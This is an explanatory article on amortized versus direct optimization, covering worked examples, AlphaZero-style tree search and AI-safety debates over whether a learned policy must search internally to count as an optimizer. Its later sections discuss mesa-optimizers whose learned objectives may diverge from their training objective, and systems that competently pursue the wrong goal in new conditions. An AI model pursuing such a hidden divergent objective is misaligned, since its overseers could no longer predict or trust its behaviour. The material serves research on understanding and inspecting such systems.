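# Amortized and Direct Optimization: Must an Optimizer Search at Decision Time?

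## Searching for an answer and using a learned mapping

In machine learning, optimization means finding an answer that scores well on some measure, called the objective, such as the length of a route or the chance of winning from a chess position. Direct optimization uses the objective to compute a good answer to each case when it arises, as a chess program does when it tries out lines of play before each move. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from cases to good answers in advance, then applies it to each new case with little computation, much as a practised player can glance at a position and move at once.

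Researchers disagree about whether an amortized system is still an optimizer after training. The dispute is partly about the word, but people who call a system an optimizer usually also expect it to have certain properties, such as competence in new situations, and those expectations can be right or wrong.

### The formulas

Write x for the case, y for a candidate answer and L(y; x) for the objective, with lower scores better. Direct optimization looks for

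y*(x) = argmin over y of L(y; x),

where "argmin" means the y at which L is smallest. Solvers rarely get there in one go. Gradient descent, the commonest method when y is a list of numbers, starts from a guess, computes the slope of L at that guess and takes a step downhill, over and over. Other methods generate many candidates and keep the best. Either way the solver does fresh work for each x, and it uses L while doing it.

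Amortized optimization needs a mapping f_φ with adjustable numbers φ, its parameters. Training looks for

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(f_φ(x); x) over the training cases,

and from then on the answer to any x is simply f_φ*(x). The argmin has moved from the answer to the parameters, and the system solves it once. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives both formulas in slightly different letters and uses the term "fully amortized" for a model that has no access to the objective when it produces an answer. An engineer could delete L after training and such a system would run exactly as before.

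Another way to train the mapping is to solve a set of training cases by direct optimization and fit f_φ to the solutions, which is a form of distillation (training a model to reproduce another system's outputs). Fitting f_φ then doesn't require evaluating L, but someone has to produce the solutions first. This method also penalises distance from y* regardless of how much the error changes L, and two answers equally far from y* can have very different scores. When the examples come from a human expert, as they often do in robotics, there may be no written objective.

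Today f_φ is usually a neural network, a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The weights are the parameters φ. Training usually starts from random weights, measures a loss (a score for how bad the outputs are) on a batch of cases, calculates how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. So training is itself direct optimization, with the weights in place of y.

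A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In an ordinary feedforward network, it takes the same number of steps for easy and hard cases. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself and can run for longer. Both kinds may give poor answers off-distribution, meaning on cases unlike those in training.

### A worked example

Let L(y; x) = (y − x²)². The right answer is y = x², where the loss is zero, but suppose the solver can only evaluate L and its slope.

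The slope with respect to y is 2(y − x²). With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent replaces y by y − 0.5(y − x²), which moves the guess halfway to the right answer. For x = 0.5, starting from y = 0, the guesses are 0.125, 0.1875, 0.21875 and so on towards 0.25. The error halves at each step for any x, because the procedure does not depend on which values of x came up before.

If the mapping must be a straight line, y = ax + b, and is trained on values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so a = 1. The averages of x² and x are 1/3 and 1/2, so b = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The trained mapping is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180, or about 0.0056.

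| x | Right answer | Line's answer | Gradient descent, three steps from y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.167 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.219 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.875 |

That 1/180 is the amortization gap, the average loss in quality from using the learned mapping's answer instead of optimizing for each case. The loss is zero near x = 0.21 and x = 0.79 and rises to 1/36, five times the mean, at the ends of the range. More training would not reduce the gap, since this is already the best line, but a richer mapping with a term in x² would eliminate it.

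Gradient descent from y = 0 has a mean squared error of 1/80 after two steps and 1/320 after three, so it becomes more accurate than the line on average at the third step, though the line is still more accurate at x = 0.75. With more steps, the solver can reach any desired accuracy, whereas the line's prediction for each x is fixed.

The two methods can be combined. Starting gradient descent from the line's answer instead of from zero brings the mean squared error down to 1/720 in one step rather than four. Amos uses the term "semi-amortized" for models that use learned parameters and also optimize the objective for each new case, and research on such models is active. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025) describes a trained network that repeatedly takes its own previous output and a fresh batch of data and produces an improved output. Several rounds helped on both familiar and unfamiliar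 problems.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs C, one search costs s and one call to the trained policy costs p. (A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does.) Handling n cases by search costs ns. Handling them with the policy costs C + np. The policy comes out cheaper once

n > C / (s − p),

and if a search costs no more than a policy call, it never does.

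Amos compares the two approaches on a model of handwritten digits. A standard gradient method took about 8 seconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems from scratch. A trained network gave solutions of the same quality in about 0.4 milliseconds, which Amos reports as a 25,000-fold speed-up. If the network had taken an hour to train (a made-up figure), it would have saved that much time after 450 batches. Training a model of this type can require solving such a batch at every step, perhaps a million times, which would take three months of computing with the gradient method and under seven minutes with the network.

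The rule compares only computation, which favors the policy by treating its answers as equal to the solver's. Amos notes that amortized methods typically cannot match the accuracy of standard solvers, and that learning the mapping often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have. If answers are easy to check, the system can send the bad ones back to the solver. When a fraction q of cases goes back and checking takes negligible computation, the break-even point becomes C / ((1 − q)s − p). With one case in ten going back, it rises from 450 batches to 500.

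### Where the term comes from

To amortize work is to spread it over many uses. The term came into this field through Bayesian inference, which works out probable causes from observed effects. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) asked how people can recognise a word or a face in a few hundred milliseconds when inference takes a lot of computation. Their answer was that people and robots face many similar problems, so they can do part of the work beforehand. They called this setting "amortized inference" and built an algorithm that learns to guess causes from effects, then corrects its guesses against the full model.

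A year later, Gershman and Goodman (2014) looked for the same thing in people in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*. They pointed out that standard inference algorithms are "memoryless", so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different questions. People, however, can reuse what they have already worked out. A viewer who at first can't make out the dalmatian in a blotchy picture can see it easily from then on.

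In their first experiment, 146 people judged which officers in a military hierarchy had defected, given what other officers had done. Answering one hard question involved answering an easier one as a step. When the easier question came first, people's answers to the two questions were correlated (r = 0.28). In the reverse order, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people also answered the hard question faster when the easier one came first. The correlation is modest, and it is evidence that people reuse stored answers, which is a weaker claim than that they learn a mapping that can handle new cases.

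The learned mapping proper arrived with the variational autoencoder, a model that generates data such as images from a short list of hidden numbers. Training one also requires working out which hidden numbers probably produced a given image. The exact answer is infeasible to compute, so the usual approach picks the best approximation from a simple family, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre and width. Older methods ran a separate optimization for every image. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, instead trained a single network, the recognition model or encoder, to output the centre and width for any image in one pass. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) introduced a similar recognition model in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. In their later survey, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019),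 Kingma and Welling call this strategy "amortized variational inference" and credit Gershman and Goodman for it.

Researchers also first measured the amortization gap carefully in variational autoencoders. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) compared the approximations produced by trained encoders with approximations optimized separately for each of up to 1,000 images. They split the total shortfall into the amortization gap and an "approximation gap", which remains even with the best bell curve because the true distribution is not a bell curve. The amortization gap made up 1.34 of 2.77 nats (a unit of log-probability) on handwritten digits, 4.22 of 7.28 on pictures of clothing, and 37.47 of 52.22 on small colour photographs. A larger encoder, which can learn a more flexible mapping, cut the gap to 1.11 on digits and 3.09 on clothing. All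 of these figures measure the loss on training images, not on new ones.

Amos's contribution was to notice that many fields had been doing this under other names. The tutorial gives a single definition that covers variational autoencoders, robot control, reinforcement learning and several branches of numerical optimization. The contrast with "direct" optimization entered AI safety debates mainly through *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a Conjecture post in which the researcher Beren Millidge argues that the two differ in their safety properties.

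### Reinforcement learning, with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The aim is a high total reward over time. A value function estimates the future reward from a given state, while Q(x, u) estimates it for taking action u in state x. The best action is then the u that maximises Q(x, u), so the agent faces a new optimization problem in every state. A learned policy amortizes this problem by mapping states directly to actions. Amos tested a policy for a simulated humanoid that maps 45 numbers describing the body to 17 joint torques, and found it about 1,000 times faster than maximising Q from scratch.

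In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. According to Kang's lecture notes, model-based methods rely mainly on planning with such a model, while model-free methods rely mainly on learning. As a first approximation, model-based methods correspond to direct optimization and model-free methods to amortized optimization.

The distinction between direct and amortized optimization does not always match the one between model-based and model-free agents. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish planning at the moment of decision from background planning, where the agent uses its model between decisions to improve a policy or value function. An agent that plans in the background is model-based, yet it may just apply a learned mapping when a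 decision is due. Conversely, a model-free agent with a learned Q-function and only a handful of actions can score every action and take the best, which is a very shallow search. Direct and amortized optimization differ in when the system optimizes against the objective, not in whether it contains a model.

### Tree search with a policy network and a value network

The best-known systems that combine the approaches play board games. Their search method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds up a tree of possible continuations from the current position by simulating games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe the plain version, which they used for the board game Hex. Each simulation walks down the tree, at each position s taking the move a with the highest value of

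r(s, a)/n(s, a) + c √(log n(s) / n(s, a)).

Here n(s) is the number of visits to position s, n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried move a there, r(s, a) is the sum of the results that followed, and c is a constant. The first term is the move's average result so far, and the second raises the score of moves the search has tried less often. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position, plays random moves to the end of the game, and passes the result back to every position on the path. After 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

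Random play gives poor estimates of a position's value, and growing the tree in every direction wastes most of the computation. Neural networks help with both problems, roughly by making the tree narrower and shallower. A policy network narrows it by assigning a probability to each move. Anthony and colleagues add a bonus to the formula that is proportional to this probability and shrinks as visits to the move increase, so the search tries moves with high probabilities first but can still switch to others. A value network makes the tree shallower by estimating the outcome directly from a position, so simulations need not run to the end of the game.

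AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a single network that takes a position and outputs a vector of move probabilities **p** and an expected result v. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program examined some 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish, and that the network guided its search toward promising lines. AlphaZero needs no separate model of the opponent because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, an agent in a symmetric two-player game can use its own policy for the other side with the roles reversed.

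Then comes the step that matters most here. AlphaZero plays games against itself, choosing each move by search, and afterwards trains the network on what the search produced. Let **π** be the search's distribution over moves, based on how often it tried each one, and let z be the final result of the game: 1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

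The first term pulls the predicted result towards the actual one. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's. The third keeps the weights small, and its constant c is unrelated to the c in the search formula. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better targets, and the cycle repeats. Anthony and colleagues developed a very similar loop, which they named Expert Iteration. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) traces the basic idea to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1960s.

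*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes search as finding strong moves from one position without learning anything that carries over to others, and a network as generalising across positions. In the terms used above, the search is direct optimization and the network's policy output is an amortized copy of its results. The search also relies on amortization, because its scores come from the network's value output except where a line of play reaches the end of the game. In practice, it therefore optimizes a learned estimate of winning.

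### The same answers by different routes

If the search is removed after training and the network simply plays its top-rated move, the network is a fixed mapping, and it can still play well. Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate plain MCTS at Hex, then played it against that search. The network used one forward pass per move, the search used 10,000 simulations, and the network won 87 of 162 games. Players of equal strength can still choose different moves, and an earlier version of the network had failed to predict the search's choice in almost half of the positions. In the x² example, however, the two methods can agree as closely as one likes, because a mapping with a squared term returns x² exactly and gradient descent gets within any chosen distance of it.

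Someone who saw only the answers could not tell those two systems apart. One searches for an answer that meets the objective each time it receives a case. The other squares its input, and any optimization that went into it ended with its training. Are both systems optimizers?

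## The view that an optimizer must search internally

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer in a way that includes only the first of those systems. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent on (y − x²)² therefore qualifies, but a mapping that squares its input doesn't, however good its answers are.

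### The parts of the definition

The search space can hold almost anything a system could choose between, such as moves, routes or, in training, weights. The candidates needn't be finished answers. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post from Conjecture, gives the example of a chess player who looks for threats, because any good plan has to deal with them. A network that did this would be searching, but a researcher who looked inside it only for complete moves might miss this.

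"Internally" means that the system itself runs the search, not just the process that produced it. Training is an optimizer, but the finished network may simply apply its learned weights without searching. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. If the network runs a search of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Their example is TreeQN, a network that estimates the value of actions by running a tree search over its own representation of future states. TreeQN's designers built that search in, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training could produce something similar. The network's own objective, the mesa-objective, could then differ from the base objective that guided training.

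An objective is usually easy to find in a handwritten program but harder to find in a trained network. A puzzle that the researcher Daniel Filan put to Hubinger in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a maze-solving program has a variable called "my_utility", which scores longer paths higher, and a careless programmer has set another variable, "my_maximizer", to a function that minimises. The program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its objective is the negative of the one the variable names suggest. So whether an objective is "explicit" must depend on how the program uses it to choose, not just on whether it has a clear label.

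A search can even work without scores. *Searching for Searching for Search* lists steps that a search may contain, including ranking options without scoring them, possibly in a way that is inconsistent overall. If a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no objective function could reproduce its choices, so it might search and still not meet the 2019 definition.

### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

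According to Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically runs rather than its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm, because a human designer did the searching before the cap existed. Similarly, they hold that training optimizes ordinary image classifiers for low error, but the classifiers generally do no optimizing themselves.

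The example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, where Filan gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan worried that someone might train a controller without realising that it does its own optimization, towards some measure that has so far gone along with the reward. Ideally, a programmer could discover this from the controller's source code before running it. If the definition of an optimizer requires watching what the system does, the programmer can apply it only after the controller is running.

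Filan was criticizing definitions that compare the world with and without the system. Under these definitions, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle lid would therefore count as optimizing for keeping water in the bottle. Filan admits that this isn't a very compelling counterexample, because some definitions also require that "optimizer" be the simplest description of the system, and a lid is more simply described as a rigid object.

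Filan therefore offers a second example, the liver, which is too complicated for that reply to apply. Without a liver, Filan would die and stop earning money, so by the same test the liver optimizes Filan's bank balance. It seems more accurate to say that it makes proteins and clears waste products from the blood.

In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes the opposite failure. A good Go player is thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to the player, Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind them, ready to take over if they vanish or start making terrible moves. Removing the player would make a win more likely, so the player fails the test despite obviously trying to win.

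These cases are a serious problem for the with-and-without comparison, but they don't refute every definition based on behaviour. Filan thinks at least one other such definition handles the Go player correctly. The cases also don't show that the lid and the liver fail to be optimizers because they don't search. Filan concluded only that a good definition should involve the internal details of the algorithm, and still knew of no satisfactory definition when looking back on the bottle-cap post later.

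### What an internal objective predicts

The view is attractive mainly because it could help people predict what a system will do in cases nobody has seen. A system that contains an objective and searches for ways to achieve it can find ways that its training never included. Someone who knows where a driver wants to go can predict that the driver will still get there after a road closes, without knowing which detour they will take. Hubinger and colleagues contrast plants, which follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance, with humans, who also plan and can therefore do things that played no part in their evolution, such as building computers.

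An observer can infer an objective from the behaviour of anything, even a bottle cap. The paper's term for this is a behavioural objective. A cap's might be "behave exactly like this cap", which is useless to know because the cap achieves it perfectly in every situation. A mesa-objective is different because the system uses it to compute each action. According to the paper, we can therefore expect it to keep steering the system when conditions change.

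On AXRP, Hubinger explained why a model's behaviour during training isn't enough to predict what it will do in new situations. Suppose a model trains on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. Its developers then give it larger mazes, with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model might get lost, go to the exit, or go to the arrow. All three are compatible with the same training record. Hubinger argued that to say which is likely, researchers need to know what kind of internals training tends to produce, and that they can study this more concretely if they define an optimizer by its internals.

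The example is a good reason to care about what a model has learned to pursue, but a weaker reason to care about whether it searches. A network with the rule "turn towards anything green" would also reach the arrow in many mazes. Search matters more for whether the model can get through a large, unfamiliar maze, and even a model that searches will fail if its search is too short or its representation of the maze is wrong.

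Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure for coherent objectives, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. One of Hubinger's examples suggests that it may not be necessary for coherent behaviour. OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, clearly behaved as if trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that the agents consisted mostly of heuristics, with little search.

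Hubinger later defended the view more modestly in a 2022 post, *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, writing that AI systems will more likely do something "weirder and more complicated than explicit search". Hubinger argued that assuming explicit search still yields definite predictions, which can be fairly accurate even if the mechanism is wrong, while assuming "something weirder" yields none. Hubinger therefore wanted anyone who dislikes the explicit search model to propose a better mechanism.

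A commenter agreed that this works for search, arguing that many other plausible mechanisms would also produce agent-like behaviour in a system that has to achieve its training objective. If so, this supports the predictions but weakens the claim that an optimizer must search, since a system could behave as predicted without searching.

### Two meanings of search

The 2019 definition also leaves "search" undefined, and in August 2022 two researchers used the word in quite different senses. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) uses it in a narrow sense, for a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. The more candidates a process considers, the more "search-like" it is. Vendrov's standard example of something that doesn't search is a thermostat, which responds directly to the temperature. Vendrov later called the narrow sense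 "selection", a term from Demski's *Selection vs Control*, though Demski does not want to reserve the word "optimization" for selection alone.

John Wentworth objected in the comments and then at length in his own post. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) defines search in the broad sense, as anything that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Generating whole plans and throwing out the bad ones is one way to search, but usually a very inefficient one.

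Wentworth's example is a busy person planning a trip to the grocery store. Stores are plentiful but free time is scarce, so the person checks the calendar before choosing a store. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the person looks for a slot near the end of the day, and then any store on the way will do. Each step rules out a huge number of plans without the person considering them individually. Wentworth holds that evaluating consequences is how one tells whether a search has worked, but that the search needn't work that way internally. The key property is that someone can retarget the process by giving it a different goal.

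Wentworth also said that AI researchers have historically used the word this way, but the record is mixed. *Chapter 3 Solving Problems by Searching*, a set of textbook notes, does describe a search algorithm as taking a search problem and returning a solution or an indication of failure. But Newell and Simon (1976), in their Turing Award lecture, described a system that generates possible solutions "one after another" until one passes a test, which is much closer to Vendrov's sense.

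### Cases that divide the two senses

Vendrov's best counterexample to the broad sense was Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving sets of linear equations. It can find the best line from the earlier x² example, for instance. The average squared error of y = ax + b is lowest where its slopes with respect to a and b are both zero, which gives two equations:

a/3 + b/2 = 1/4

a/2 + b = 1/3

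Subtracting half of the second equation from the first leaves a/12 = 1/12, so a = 1. Putting that into the second gives b = −1/6. The method finds the best possible line without evaluating any others.

Vendrov thought it would be strange to call this search, and pointed out that Wentworth's definition seemed to include it. Wentworth replied that he does treat search and a narrow notion of optimization as roughly synonymous. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, agreed with Vendrov about a similar case, matrix inversion for least-squares problems. Sourbut would call the inversion a powerful heuristic and keep "search" for proposing a method and judging whether it suits the problem.

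Elimination is clearly direct optimization, because it works out the answer from the objective when the case arises. It also finds the optimum for any new objective of the right type, so anyone who knows the objective can predict the result. This is the property that made internal search seem important. If prediction is the reason for caring about optimizers, the narrow sense of "optimizer" wrongly excludes elimination.

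Vendrov and Wentworth both count gradient descent as search, but for different reasons. Vendrov does so because it typically evaluates the objective at millions of points on realistic problems. Wentworth does so because it works for a very wide class of objectives, though he adds that almost none of its progress comes from evaluating candidates, since it uses the slopes to choose where to go next.

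They might disagree about a system that runs only five steps. Vendrov considered one that takes five steps through a billion-dimensional space and then acts, and judged it not very search-like because whatever supplied the starting point and the error signal did most of the optimizing. That seems right for such a system, but the number of steps alone doesn't determine how search-like a system is. In the x² example, five steps from zero remove 31/32 of the error, so the steps do nearly all the optimizing. Whether a system searches in the broad sense depends on whether the same procedure would also return good answers for other objectives.

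Humans are the most awkward case for this view, because they are the paper's main example of what a learned optimizer can achieve. Vendrov estimated that a person working on a hard problem directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities and relies on abstraction and analogy for the rest. This is barely search in the narrow sense. Wentworth, however, treats people as the model of a general-purpose searcher, because they can take on almost any job and work out how to do it.

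Filan asked Hubinger on AXRP whether someone who jumps at a loud noise, or just does what the calendar says, is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought people are mesa-optimizers because they plan at least sometimes, and planning may change the heuristics they follow the rest of the time. But Hubinger called people a "relatively non-central" example and couldn't say what their objective is, noting that people have long been trying to work out what human values are. The brain may contain an objective that nobody can write down, but it is hard to justify calling that objective "explicitly represented".

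| Case | Search in the narrow sense? | Search in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent, many steps | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent, five steps | Barely | Yes, if it gives good answers for many objectives |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | Yes, if the problems it solves are varied enough |
| Person planning a shopping trip | Slightly | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No, since it can only pursue a temperature |
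| Mapping that squares its input | No | No, since nobody can give it another objective |

Vendrov and another commenter disagreed about whether AlphaZero's policy network performs search without the tree search around it. The commenter said it definitely does, while Vendrov expected that it doesn't. When the commenter wondered whether they were using different definitions, Vendrov said they probably were, and then loosened the narrower one to include systems that don't literally go through candidate solutions but behave roughly as if they do, especially off-distribution. But a fixed mapping with no internal search could meet this looser definition, because it depends only on behaviour.

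## The view that optimization is judged by its effects

Several accounts define optimization only by what a system brings about. By these definitions, a policy that never searches can still be an optimizer, and we can tell whether it is one without inspecting its internals.

### Optimization power in bits

The best-known measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes and asks how small a target the process hit:

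optimization power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached / number of all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an optimizer that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so it scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. Reaching an outcome in the best 1/1024 scores 10 bits. A chess program that reaches such an outcome scores 10 bits whether it examines a million positions or recalls the move from memory.

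The x² example shows the same thing. Let x be 0.5, so the right answer is 0.25, and suppose a random guess is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Three steps of gradient descent from zero give 0.219. One guess in 16 would do at least as well, so that answer scores 4 bits. The fitted line gives 0.333, which one guess in six would match or beat, so it scores 2.6 bits. At x = 0.75 the line does better, scoring 4.6 bits to gradient descent's 2.8.

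These scores depend on the baseline. If the random guesses ranged from 0 to 2 instead, all four scores would rise by one bit, although neither method would have changed. Yudkowsky points out that people judging a solution tend to use their own abilities as the baseline, so a solution that looks obvious to a human may seem unimpressive, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it.

The measure also does not account for the effort spent on optimizing. One commenter on the post complained that it leaves out the number of trials, which is much of the difference between direct and amortized optimization. Yudkowsky was aware of the issue and illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once, while the program had to optimize each game individually. He concluded that optimization power alone is not enough to measure how impressive a solution is.

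### Systems that recover from disturbance

A lucky accident can score many bits, but Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020) excludes most accidents. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate with another number while it is running, the next steps will correct the error. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer. A team building a house is similar, because if somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders will put it back. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Filan's bottle cap doesn't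 qualify either, because water that gets out has no tendency to go back in, so Flint can exclude it without requiring search.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimizer on this view, which some readers may find too generous. Flint treats it as a weak case on a continuous scale. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over any barrier makes the system a stronger optimizer, because it can then overcome more kinds of disturbance.

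A thermostat does no searching, yet it fits the definition well if the system includes the room and the heater. With the dial at 20 °C, the room ends up near 20 whether it starts at 10 or 17, and it returns there after someone opens and closes a window. Turning the dial changes the target, a property Flint calls retargetability.

A trained policy can do the same if it acts repeatedly. Amos tested one such policy on a simulated humanoid. If something pushes the humanoid, the next observation will reflect the push, and a good policy will respond with torques that restore the humanoid's balance. The correction comes from applying the same mapping to a new observation.

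Gradient descent has this structure too. In the x² example, each step applies a fixed mapping that takes the current guess and returns a guess half as far from the right answer. The procedure converges because the computer feeds each output back in as the next input, whereas a policy's output affects its next input through the environment.

A fixed mapping doesn't qualify as an optimizing system without a loop. Flint says a feedforward network that identifies faces in images is an AI system but not an optimizing system. The same goes for a program that squares its input once, because nothing would correct its answer if someone overwrote it. So the same network might be part of an optimizing system in one setting and not in another.

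This suits Flint, who attributes optimization to whole systems and thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part is the optimizer. Flint compares asking this about the liver in Filan's example to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. That answer works well for livers, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know what a trained network will do in another environment.

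### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* argues that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process can try any candidate, gets feedback on each one, and is judged only on its final output. Training a neural network is an example, since bad early weights don't matter if the final ones are good. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best one, so every steering decision matters.

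This affects how to measure optimization power. In a selection process, the candidates and the objective are explicit, so an observer can compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate. A controller takes only one path, so the observer has to make assumptions about the others. The observer may also have to infer the target, because a controller doesn't have to represent it.

Demski describes a series of increasingly capable systems:

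| System | What it does | Control? | Selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Stays in place, with nothing to sense or act with | Hardly | No |
| Thermostat | Senses the temperature and corrects it | Yes | No |
| Plant | Pursues complicated ends in a complicated environment, with no apparent target stored inside | Yes | No |
| Guided missile | Tracks its target with a simple model of the world and probably steers by formula | Yes | Probably not |
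| Chess program | Considers many moves before making one it cannot take back | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program clearly meets the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues. Demski thought that systems start to resemble agents before they meet that definition, and that it leaves out some powerful ones. Demski also described search as the best known way to build a very powerful controller, which would explain why search and powerful control so often occur together.

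A system can also search internally without optimizing in Flint's sense. One commenter suggested that this is impossible, but another replied that a system searches within its own model of the world, and if that model is wrong, the system may not optimize anything outside itself.

Demski tried to make the distinction between selection and control precise but found a counterexample each time. Selection can't mean having perfect feedback, because training often relies on noisy estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two types of analysis rather than two types of object. Someone measuring how well a chess program plays against humans treats it as a controller, while someone studying how it compares moves treats it as a selection process. On that reading, two people could disagree about whether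 a policy is an optimizer only because one is looking at its results and the other at its computation.

### Barnett's case against the narrow term

Matthew Barnett argued that the term "mesa-optimizer", as Hubinger and colleagues define it, is too narrow to cover the systems people worry about. One reason is that humans fit the definition awkwardly, since Barnett estimates that they usually consider at most three or four alternatives when making a decision.

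Barnett also gives the example of a small feedforward network that learns to move around a maze containing keys and chests. In training, going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward, so the network may learn to do that. It doesn't need to search to do this, but it would keep collecting keys in a maze where more keys were useless. Barnett's concern is that a system can competently do the wrong thing in new conditions, whether or not it searches.

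One reader asked for a realistic example of a dangerous system that doesn't search. Barnett conceded that the argument was incomplete and later offered a simulated lunar lander. Another reader compared three prisoners: one who plans an escape all day, one who plans for an hour a day, and one who never plans. The second is nearly as great a risk as the first, even though he spends most of the day not planning. This answers Barnett's point about humans well, because occasional planning may be enough to make someone dangerous. It doesn't affect the point about the key-collecting network, which never plans.

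Barnett suggested that "optimizer" could instead cover any system that people can usefully interpret as pursuing a goal, but also thought that examining a system's internals often leads to a better interpretation. For example, the rule "follow the wall until a key is in sight, then go to it" predicts the network's movements more precisely than the goal "get as many keys as possible".

### The intentional stance

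The idea of interpreting a system by its goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. An observer taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

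In chess, for example, a player typically has many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win can ignore the rest. The assumption works equally well for a program that searches and for a strong policy network that does not, because the observer needs only the position and the goal.

Dennett goes further and holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense. The effects-based view of optimization requires only the weaker claim that a goal can be a good basis for prediction when nobody knows the mechanism, or when the mechanism contains no search.

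### Can anything be described as maximizing something?

Dennett himself raised the objection that his view would make everything an intentional system. We could treat the lectern in a lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) adds the example of a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C, whose goal could be to set the temperature to 20 °C. The paper also cites a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour: a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does.

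Dennett answers that the lectern's supposed beliefs and desires add no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stay where it was, and Dennett chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, without adding that it wants to. A goal is worth mentioning when an observer can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take to get there.

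This seems to make optimization depend on how much the observer knows. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street and so don't need to talk about goals. They would still miss a pattern, because a broker can order the same 500 shares with countless different finger movements, all with much the same effect on the market. Dennett holds that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

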